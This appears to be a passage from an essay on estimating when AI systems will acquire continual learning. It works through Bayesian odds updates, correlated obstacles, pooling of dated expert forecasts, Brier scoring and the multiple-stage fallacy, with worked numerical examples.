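It is best to choose the starting rate, the second step, before reading anyone's forecast, because it is hard to choose impartially once one knows what answer is expected.

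### Updating the odds

The adjustments are easiest to make in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the gap will close in time) / P(evidence, if it won't)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability that the gap will close within three years, and a laboratory then demonstrates a large model that learns from months of unsorted office work. The forecaster thinks there was a 30% chance of seeing this by now if the gap will close in that time, and a 10% chance if it won't. The demonstration is three times as likely in the first case, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the probability rises to 43%.

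Impressive evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model looked through its own failures on maths problems. It found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that pattern in its weights. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thinks people may one day cite the work as a turning point. But the model had graded answers to work from, and the edit helped it finish problems without teaching it anything about a particular job. A result like this is almost as likely if AI fails the trial in twenty offices in 2029 as if it passes. A ratio of 1.1 would raise a probability of 20% to about 22%.

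The method goes wrong most easily when a forecaster counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a trend in scores implies a 40% chance of closure. The forecaster doubles the odds because laboratories are buying more computing power, then doubles them again because researchers keep finding better methods, which raises the estimate to 73%. But more computing power and better methods caused the scores to rise, so the trend already includes their effect. Only a change of pace would justify an adjustment, for instance if computing power were about to grow faster than it did while the scores were rising.

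### Several routes and a shared obstacle

Another way to build an estimate is to give each route its own probability. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the choice of routes to flight, since engineers built aeroplanes without working out how to flap wings. A model might pass the office trial by keeping notes in a long context, by updating its weights, or because broad training had made it good enough from the start. If the routes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

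P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With 40%, 30% and 20%, this gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 66%.

The routes probably aren't independent, though. All of them need some way to tell good office work from bad when feedback is scarce. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody solves this in time and that every route then fails. For the routes to keep their overall chances of 40%, 30% and 20%, they must have chances of 80%, 60% and 40% if somebody does solve it. The chance that at least one works is then

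0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 48%

The forecaster's estimate for each route is unchanged, but the total has fallen by 18 points. The error is much smaller when every route is unlikely to succeed. If the routes have probabilities of 15%, 10% and 5%, the formula gives 27%, and the same shared obstacle lowers the total to 25%.

An industry-wide slowdown would also affect every route at once. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. Other obstacles are specific to one route. For example, *State of Continual Learning in 2026* (2026) lists growing models, complicated routing and the cost of deployment as drawbacks of methods that reduce forgetting by adding new parts to the model for each task. These drawbacks would not stop a system that relies on notes.

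### Dated forecasts for continual learning

People who forecast continual learning often have different events in mind. The table gives their wording as closely as possible.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps "another 5 to 10 years" |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | December 2025 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
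| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | A single model that learns on the job | "A good chance" within one or two years |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | An AI video editor as good as a human one after six months | About even odds within one to three years; 95% to 99% within ten |
| Adam Khoja | October 2025 | A score of at least 95% on a ten-part definition of AGI | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
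| Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, Oak Lab | 2026 | A trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts | No date |
| Bing Liu | January 2026 | A system that gathers its own training data from new experience and keeps its old knowledge | No date |

Amodei gave both of his forecasts when Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, pressed him on whether AI could do a job like video editing without learning from experience. One idea he mentioned was to make the context longer, which he called an engineering problem. His "good chance" therefore covers routes that Liu would not accept as continual learning. As head of Anthropic, Amodei sees unpublished research that outsiders don't, but he also raises money from people who hope he is right. The same applies to Douglas, and Sutton and Javed have a new company to promote. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton's proposed cure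 for forgetting draws on their own algorithm, continual backprop. Patel has less inside information but has spent many hours trying to get models to do the job in question. Liu has no product to sell, though a researcher who has spent a career on a problem may be slow to accept that a workaround has solved it.

A forecast of AGI can imply a minimum probability that models will acquire continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott, who place this ability one standard breakthrough away, give it a tenth of the weight in their AGI score. A model that scored zero on it, as GPT-5 did, could reach at most 90% overall. Reaching 95%, the threshold for AGI in Khoja's forecast, takes at least half marks on continual learning, so his probability of half marks by a given date can't be lower than his probability of AGI by then. If the chance that AGI has not arrived falls by the same proportion each year between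 the two dates in his forecast, the probability of half marks by the end of 2029 must be at least 68%. He has since written that newer models make him more confident in the forecast.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, moved his AGI forecast earlier during 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he saw a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not with models built exactly like today's. Early in the year, Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* quoted him saying that learning continuously "has not been cracked yet". By October he thought AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). Anyone who thinks AGI requires learning on the job can also read his AGI forecast as a forecast that this gap will close.

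### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong. Developers still freeze their models' weights at release, and in November Patel still thought that GPT-6 could not learn to be his video editor. Transformer, which quotes the forecast, doesn't say how to test for "a satisfying way", so Douglas could reply that notes and long contexts have become satisfying enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which predicted only that these would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, has done better so far. For instance, better memory settings helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, although it only had to remember things within a game, over far less than six months.

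Patel's prediction that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026 is harder to score, because it depends on a label. Prediction markets are meant to be more exact. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* has put the chance at 40%, though with very little play money staked. The breakthrough must be conceptual, widely accepted and present in publicly available models, so a promising paper or scaling alone is not enough. Nothing in the public record clearly meets those terms. A second market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, includes "a significant advance in continual learning", which requires a model to remember facts or skills over a long period, as a human does. One commenter considered using a benchmark to judge this but could not tell what score would be high enough.

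Other forecasts for 2026 were too conservative. In January, Planned Obsolescence predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete that year, and by early March the prediction already looked too low. Douglas's missed date is therefore a reason to distrust forecasts that continual learning will arrive very soon, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in general.

### Pooling rival forecasts

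A forecaster has to convert forecasts to the same date before combining them. If the closure rate is constant and someone's median wait is m years, the chance of closure within three years is 1 − 2^(−3/m). Amodei's even odds within three years give 50%. In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo put even odds on the end of 2028, a median wait of three and a half years, which converts to 45%. Patel's newest forecast, from November, is that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. If that is his median and he means the end of the year, it converts to 41%. His older forecast of 2032 would have given 26%. With a constant rate, each median date moves back as time passes without success, which seems fair for people who have already seen one forecast fail.

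A scenario date should not go into this formula. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, places continual learning in early 2027, but Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave even odds of it arriving by a date almost two years later.

A good way to pool such figures is to average their log-odds and convert the average back to a probability. For 41%, 45% and 50%, the result is 45%, the same as an ordinary average. The two methods differ more when a forecaster is nearly certain. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5% and the log-odds average is 9%. Averaging log-odds gives the 1% forecast more weight, which is appropriate only if that forecaster has a reason to be so confident. A forecast of exactly zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

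These forecasters read and interview one another, so it would be a mistake to multiply their forecasts together as if each were separate evidence. Patel and Kokotajlo, for example, both expect AI to speed up research, and treating their views as independent would partly count the same argument twice. Averaging the forecasts avoids most of this double counting, but it can be too cautious when forecasters hold different private evidence that points the same way.

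### Whether agents learn from one research task to the next

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) is a good example of new evidence that should move the estimate. The paper tests five AI agents on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use at different stations. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. It either kept its conversation, files and results from the earlier problems or started each problem afresh, and its weights stayed fixed in both conditions.

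Experience helped the agents find good solutions sooner. Qin and colleagues tracked the best solution each agent had found so far and averaged its quality over the half hour. On a 100-point scale, keeping experience raised this average for all five agents, by between 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 21.3 for Kimi K3. The agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 at the end. Experience changed the quality of their final solutions by between −0.9 and +7.6 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained substantially.

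Continual Learning Bench measures gain as a share of the room left for improvement. The stronger models gained least on this measure. Sonnet 4.6's final improvement was about 26%, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each at about −4%. The stronger models may have needed less help, because they already did well from a fresh start.

Qin and colleagues also ran one series in which agents began each problem afresh but received agent-written summaries of earlier experiments, either from the same series or from an unrelated one. Relevant summaries gave three of the four agents a better first solution but did not reliably improve the final one. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated summaries helped the final result about as much as relevant ones. The logs show agents applying an old lesson too broadly, or replacing a sound solution with one that fitted the practice data too closely.

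This should lower the probability that AI passes the office trial by 2029, because managers grade the last month's work, and starting faster would do little to improve that. It weakens the case for notes in particular. The reduction should be small, though, because five half-hour problems are very different from six months in an office. An agent that starts a machine-learning problem afresh can rediscover what it needs by running experiments, but it can't find out that way which client hates phone calls. On the artificial datasets, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later problem than on the first, so experience may build up over a longer series. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs.

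Suppose results this weak had a 60% chance of appearing if the gap will close by 2029 and a 75% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, which lowers an estimate of 24% to 20%.

### A worked estimate

The following calculation demonstrates the method. Several inputs are guesses, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others. The date is December 2029. The loose test is whether any AI system improves as much as skilled people do on Continual Learning Bench, once the human scores exist. The strict test is the trial in twenty offices, which also accepts notes and long contexts.

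| Input | Loose | Strict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 50% | 18% | Loose: half of the fixed tests in the earlier table closed within three years. Strict: the problem's age, averaged over two start dates |
| Speed of research | 1.4 | 1.4 | METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models |
| Ratio for score trend | 1 | 1 | The benchmark has no newer results to extrapolate |
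| Ratio for cause of failure | 1.5 | 1.5 | Part of what is missing is memory, which software can supply |
| Ratio for Qin and colleagues' results | 0.8 | 0.8 | Experience sped agents up but barely improved their final work |
| Ratio for laboratories' spending | 1 | 0.9 | They still pay for training environments for particular kinds of office work |
| Other forecasts | 68% | 45% | Khoja's implied minimum; the pool of Patel, Kokotajlo and Amodei |

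For the strict test, the faster research raises the starting chance to 1 − 0.82^1.4, or 24%, which is odds of 0.32. Then

0.32 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.346

which is a probability of 26%. Averaging the log-odds of this and the forecasters' 45% gives 35%. For the loose test, the same steps give 62% after the speed-up, 66% after the ratios and 67% after pooling.

The ratio for the cause of failure is only 1.5 because several of the past gaps used to set the starting rate also closed when somebody supplied a missing part. A larger ratio would count that evidence twice. The speed-up does not have this problem because the starting rates come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research.

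Changing one input at a time shows which matter most for the strict estimate of 35%.

| Input | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Strict, loose | 35%, 67% |
| Starting chance | 6%, 43% | 22%, 51% |
| Weight on other forecasts | None, all | 26%, 45% |
| Speed of research | 1.1, 2.9 | 32%, 45% |
| Ratio for cause of failure | 1, 3 | 30%, 43% |
| Ratio for Qin and colleagues' results | 0.5, 1 | 30%, 37% |

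The estimate depends most on the definition and almost as much on the starting chance, which depends mainly on whether we count from 1989 or 2022. A fair estimate would be about 35% for the office trial, with a range from 20% to 50%, and about 67% for the benchmark. The benchmark figure falls to 55% if the starting chance is the earlier table's overall 27%, and rises to 80% with METR's highest speed. For a test that accepted only changes to the weights, the estimate would have to start near the 6% for catastrophic forgetting, and notes would not count.

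Two people who disagree about continual learning should first check that they mean the same test, then compare their starting rates. Disagreement about what Qin and colleagues found would change the answer by only seven percentage points.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If no AI has passed the office trial by December 2029, the 35% forecast scores

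(0.35 − 0)² = 0.12

and if one has, it scores 0.42. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty, because forecasters who state the probability they believe will get the best score on average by their own lights.

A single outcome can't show who forecasts well, since an event that a good forecaster gives a 35% chance should still happen about a third of the time. Judging forecasters takes probabilities for twenty or more deficits, with the scores averaged. Counting correct predictions is less informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether those predictions were long shots, which would make the record excellent, or safe ones, which would make it poor. Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025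 as correct, but a prediction that AGI won't arrive next year is easy to get right. A sceptic's score is more informative when compared with the score of someone who simply assumes that nothing dramatic will happen.

Both sides can also write down in advance what would change their minds. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to "pre-commit now to a specific line" that would prove them wrong if a model crossed it. He drew such lines himself around 2021, when he doubted that next-token prediction could produce more than a few coherent paragraphs, and he admits that models went far past them. He offers optimists a similar test, saying he would become much more sceptical of very fast progress if a year or two passed without a paper or product that used one generation of models to train the next.

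For continual learning, a sceptic should record a probability for the office trial, the result that would count as crossing the line, and whether a pass would change their view of when transformative AI will arrive. The last item makes it clear if the sceptic later switches to a different missing ability. An optimist should name the route they expect to work and an early sign of it, with a date. For example, the two might agree to check whether any system's average gain on Continual Learning Bench exceeds 50%, about twice the best result so far, by the end of 2027. Suppose they also agree, before the result is known, that this has a 70% chance of happening if the office gap will close by 2029 and a 20% chance if it won't. An initial estimate of 35% that the gap will close by then would rise to 65% after a success and fall to 17% after a failure.

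## Combining the estimate with the claim that the ability is necessary

Someone who gives AI a 35% chance of passing the office trial by the end of 2029 has put a probability on one premise of a missing-ingredient argument. People usually state the other premise, that the ability is necessary, as a fact, but it is also uncertain and needs its own probability.

Let N be the claim that the outcome needs the ability D, and let C be the event that the gap in D closes by date t. The gap blocks the outcome if N is true and C has not happened. The probability of that is

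B = P(N) × P(not C given N)

Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that automating most office work requires continual learning, and a 50% chance that, if it does, the gap will still be open at date t. Then the chance that the gap blocks automation at date t is B = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the chance of automation by then is at most 65%. The forecaster could correctly predict that the gap will last and still be wrong about automation, because there is a 30% chance that automation doesn't require continual learning.

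### Why the result is only a ceiling

The probability of automation is lower than the remaining 65%, because other obstacles could prevent it. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt's view in 2025 that something other than the inability to learn on the job held AI back on most useful tasks. At the time, agents failed at software work that takes a person three hours, mostly because they got confused. If other obstacles would stop automation in 40% of the remaining cases, the probability of automation is 0.65 × 0.6, or 39%.

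The outcome may also arrive well after the gap closes. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said he had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was a year or two away. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He said it might take one or two years, and possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Large companies have to get a new tool through legal and security reviews and then explain it to thousands of staff.

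If the outcome comes two years after the gap closes, the gap has to close at least two years before date t. Suppose t is six years away and the forecaster's 50% chance of closure by t assumes a constant closure rate. The chance that the gap closes within four years is then 1 − 2^(−4/6), or 37%. B rises to 0.7 × 0.63 = 0.44, and the ceiling falls from 65% to 56%.

The formula also uses the chance that the gap lasts *given* that the outcome needs D, which can differ from the overall chance that it lasts. If office work turns out to need learning on the job, that will probably be because much of it depends on judgement nobody has written down. Such work would also be hard to learn from notes, so a model might have to change its weights to learn it. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* explains why training a model to imitate a good learner may not remove that need. Once its weights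 are frozen, the imitating model would have to reproduce in its temporary internal state what the learner achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps.

Suppose the gap has a 50% chance of closing overall, but a 70% chance if the outcome doesn't need D. With P(N) at 0.7, the chance of closure given N is (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.7, or 41%, which raises B from 0.35 to 0.41. Incentives would lower B, because laboratories would work harder on an ability they needed.

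### Switching definitions halfway

Changing the definition of D usually moves P(N) and P(not C given N) in opposite directions. A more demanding definition makes the outcome less likely to need all of D and the gap more likely to last. The table below uses illustrative numbers for a date around 2035. The trial in twenty offices falls under the loose definition because it accepts notes.

| Definition of D | P(N) | P(not C given N) | B |
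|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: lasting learning that changes the model's weights | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Loose: getting better at a job by any means, and staying better | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Necessity from the loose definition, persistence from the strict one | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The last row shows the main error in arguments of this kind, which is to switch definitions partway through. Someone might argue that AI won't replace employees for decades because no employer would keep a worker who never got better at the job, and neural networks have overwritten old knowledge since at least 1989. The point about employers is convincing under the loose definition, while the point about networks is convincing under the strict one. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.63, more than twice the result of using either definition throughout.

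Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse. They might use the strict definition to say that software doesn't have to learn the way a brain does, then the loose one to say that memory files are getting better quickly. Multiplying the two resulting estimates gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is too low on either definition.

A forecaster who isn't sure which kind of learning the outcome needs can combine the definitions properly. Anything that needs the strict ability also needs the loose one, so the table implies a 30% chance that the outcome needs weight changes, a 60% chance that it needs only the loose ability, and a 10% chance that it needs neither. If the loose gap is equally likely to last in the first two cases, then

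B = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.39

Patel avoids the error by arguing that the strict ability is necessary. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he says AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if they are "forced to just write Markdown files from session to session". In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he adds an argument about memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens take about 320 gigabytes. People instead compress what they experience, and he thinks this compression is part of how they form general ideas.

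Anyone persuaded by this should raise the 0.3. At 0.8, the strict definition gives B = 0.56, which makes the argument strong but heavily dependent on the claim that notes will fail. The memory figure is weak support for that claim, because notes stored as text take up only a few bytes per token until the model reads them. The point about compression is better support, since a model might have notes on a hundred of a client's decisions and still not grasp the client's taste.

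### What coding agents imply about necessity

The February interview is a good example of evidence about P(N). Patel said that models did about a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but that he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei answered that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company was not one of the main complaints about it.

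Patel replied that coding is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought this supported his side, because a model that can do the work after reading the codebase into its context window has picked up what a new engineer might take six months to learn.

Both points can be right. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* calls Patel's comparison reasonably apt, but points out that people in other jobs could also write more down. It predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of a video editor's tasks by keeping copious notes, if it were given as much human attention over six months as a new editor gets.

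A forecaster might start with a 70% probability that automating most office work needs the strict ability, written P(N). If the ability isn't necessary, there was perhaps a 90% chance that coding agents would become this useful without it. If it is necessary, that chance was lower, perhaps 20% without Patel's explanation and 50% with it. The success of coding agents would then lower P(N) to 34% without his explanation, but only to 56% with it. Their success is still evidence against necessity, but Patel's explanation makes that evidence less than half as strong.

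Jobs that produce few written records would be a better test. If agents became as useful in sales or video editing as they are in programming, while still keeping only notes, P(N) should fall a lot. If companies recorded everything they could and the agents still stopped improving after a week, P(N) should rise.

P(N) also depends on the outcome, and should be lower for AI companies' revenue than for replacing employees one for one. Amodei was claiming that these companies could earn trillions of dollars without continual learning, and that broad training plus long contexts "may just be enough" for his country of geniuses. Patel was talking about handing over an actual job. One respondent to Patel's 2025 essay, whose reply Zvi collected, asks whether a transformed economy needs humanlike labour, or whether firms could rearrange their work around what models do well. If the gap has a 50% chance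 of lasting, values of P(N) from 0.34 to 0.7 give a B of 0.17 to 0.35.

### Several gaps at once

Sceptics usually name more than one missing ability. Suppose there are four, and each has a 20% chance of blocking the outcome. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

If they are fully correlated, so that all of them block the outcome or none does, the chance is only 20%. The same four estimates can therefore support quite different conclusions.

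Gaps are correlated when they share a cause. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes continual learning and sample efficiency as deeply connected. A model gets little data from any one job, so it can learn on the job only if it can learn from few examples. A method that let models update their weights from a handful of examples would do much to close both gaps, and without such a method both might stay open. Counting them as two independent obstacles would therefore overstate the difficulty.

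Shared research effort has a similar effect. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that AI speeds up research a great deal, in which case each of the four gaps has only a 5% chance of blocking the outcome. Otherwise each has a 65% chance. The overall figure for each gap is still 20%, but the chance that at least one blocks the outcome is now

1 − (0.75 × 0.95⁴ + 0.25 × 0.35⁴) = 39%

Competition for researchers and computing power could instead make the gaps negatively correlated, since a laboratory that concentrates on memory may neglect robotics. In the extreme case, where no two gaps block the outcome together, the total would be 80%. Negative correlation seems less likely, because general improvements in models have tended to raise many abilities at once.

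Correlation also explains how someone can list many gaps and still expect AGI soon. In an interview in early 2025, Demis Hassabis said models lacked reliable reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and could not come up with their own scientific hypotheses. He then said AGI was probably three to five years away. If each of these four abilities has an 85% chance of arriving within five years, the chance that all four do is 52% if they are independent, and as high as 85% if they arrive together. His forecast is therefore consistent with his list, though it may still be wrong.

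A longer list is therefore not automatically a stronger case. The extra entries may be old ones under new names, as when a sceptic counts hallucination and unreliability separately. Small overestimates also add up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that anyone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the chance of each. Suppose a sceptic lists ten independent gaps and gives each a 10% chance of blocking the outcome, when the right figure is 3%. The chance that at least one gap blocks it then comes out at 65% instead of 26%, although each estimate was only seven points too high.

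### What each side has to establish

The outcome can happen by date t only if every gap it needs closed has closed by then, so a missing-ingredient argument succeeds only if at least one of those gaps will still be open at t.

If there are four independent gaps and each has an 80% chance of not blocking the outcome, the chance that none of them blocks it is only 41%. Optimists often argue as if each gap could be dealt with separately. They show that reasoning improved, then memory, then planning, and conclude that nothing stands in the way. An optimist who wants a higher figure has to argue either that the gaps will close together or that some of them don't need to close for the outcome to happen.

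Sceptics have the easier task because they need only one obstacle, but that obstacle must both last and involve a necessary ability. Suppose AI lacks ten abilities, and each gap independently has a 50% chance of lasting until date t. At least one gap will almost certainly last (99.9%). But if each ability has only a 5% chance of being necessary, the chance that AI will still lack a necessary ability is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. AI will probably still be worse than people at something in 2035, but this alone is very weak evidence about whether it will have transformed the economy.

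### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had listed six stages Trump would have to pass and given each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, uses this as the main example of an error he thinks is common. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's method, his chance of passing the other two was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

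Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, finds three faults in estimates that multiply the probabilities of several stages. The most important is that people rarely adjust enough for the success of earlier stages, even though they know each probability should assume it. To estimate Trump's chance of winning a fifth stage, for example, they have to imagine that he has won four and that they were wrong about him, which is hard to do. They also overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so almost anything looks improbable once they divide it into enough stages.

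The example with fast and slow research shows how large the adjustment can be. Each of the four gaps has an 80% chance of not blocking the outcome. But if three of them don't block it, research is probably going fast, and the chance that the fourth won't block it either rises to 94%. A cautious forecaster who has given 80% for three gaps may well give 80% for the fourth too, without making this adjustment.

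The dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* has a more extreme example, in which a sceptic divides an event with a 90% chance of happening into 24 conditions. Giving each condition a 95% chance sounds generous, but multiplying them as if they were independent produces 29%. Each condition would need a 99.6% chance for the result to be 90%. One character imagines somebody arguing this way against image generators, treating hands, birds, composition and colour as separate problems they would have to master. Image generators did master these, because the problems were related.

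Multiplying stages can still be valid, because the probability that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. If a plan needs ten things to go right and each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have gone right, the plan has a 3% chance of success. A reader of the dialogue calls it the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" when people conclude that one should never multiply stages. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

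Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) apply the method to AI with unusual care in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, and they multiply the conditional probabilities of ten steps. They give a 60% chance that somebody invents the algorithms and, if so, a 40% chance that somebody finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people. The other steps include cheap enough computing (16%), good robots (60%), enough chips and electricity (46%) and no war that derails progress (70%). The product of all ten is 0.4%.

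They acknowledge that any framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they check their own framework for the two best-known errors. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes, and they made the later steps conditional on the earlier ones, for instance by assuming that a world with AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does.

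Their estimate is still very sensitive to the size of those adjustments. If every probability moved halfway to certainty, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the product would rise from 0.4% to 12%. The 60% for robots seems low, because it assumes a world that already has AGI that learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, which would provide a lot of cheap engineering talent.

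Missing abilities explain only a small part of why the estimate is so low. If both software steps were certain, the product would still be just 1.7%, because the other eight steps are unlikely to all happen. Allowing a 30% chance that the outcome doesn't need faster-than-human learning raises the probability for that step from 40% to 58% and the total from 0.4% to 0.6%. The estimate depends mainly on cost, manufacturing and politics, so it gives little support to the view that AGI is far off because models can't learn.

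Some sceptics suggest asking forecasters when AI will gain each missing ability, and expect this to push back their dates for AGI. It probably would, but the change would be hard to interpret, because the forecasters might have noticed obstacles they had forgotten or might have multiplied probabilities that were too low. One check is to ask them only about the last missing ability, assuming AI already has all the others, and see whether their answer differs from their first one.

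### A claim of near-certainty

In October 2025 a forum post put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%. The writer compared this to the chance of Jill Stein winning the 2028 US presidential election as the Green Party's candidate. The post defines AGI as a system that is at least as good as people at learning from few examples, being reliable, adapting to new situations and having original ideas.

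A single missing ability can justify such a figure only if B is above 0.999. B is the product of P(N) and P(not C given N), and neither factor can be smaller than the product, so both must also be above 0.999. For AGI, P(N) meets this condition by definition, because a system without the four abilities would not count as AGI. But the post also says that only a system with these abilities could automate all human labour, and that version of N could be false. One commenter replied that AI could automate everything while needing more examples than people do. If there is at least a 1% chance that the commenter is right, the missing abilities alone can't push the probability of full automation below 1%.

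For AGI as the post defines it, a low probability has to come from the other factor, the chance that the gaps close. If the four gaps are independent, an 18% chance of closing each by 2032 gives a 0.1% chance of closing all four. Correlation between the gaps matters most here. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI takes over most AI research in time, and that each gap would then have an 80% chance of closing. That possibility alone gives AGI a 2% chance, twenty times the post's limit. To stay under 0.1%, the writer would have to put the chance of such a speed-up below about one in 400. That is very hard to defend now that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic has attributed most of a recent speed-up in progress there to AI doing research.

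The post argues that language models won't scale to AGI, and that a new paradigm would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI in seven years. A commenter pointed out that language models had gone from an obscure research paper in 2018 to passing doctoral exams in 2025. When asked for a reason, the writer called the claim an intuition from watching the field, and mentioned that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, took 41 years to go from invention in 1970 to breakthrough in 2011. Even that comparison doesn't support "extremely unlikely". If such developments take 41 years on average, and an unfinished one has the same chance of finishing each year, about 16% of them finish within seven years. The commenter said that an estimate of below 20% would have been close enough not to challenge.

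In the comments, the writer gave the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as an example of something that would expose any current system, since the best scores were under 30%. By Christmas, Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles. This doesn't refute the forecast, because solving a set of puzzles is much less than being able to adapt to anything new. But a forecaster who is 99.9% confident should be surprised to see such an example fail within about two months.

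The writer was also "upwards of 95%" confident that the chance was so low. At 95% confidence, there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong. If AGI by 2032 had a 10% chance in that case, its overall probability would be at least 0.5%, several times the limit. The two figures are compatible only if AGI would have less than a 2% chance even if the reasoning is wrong.
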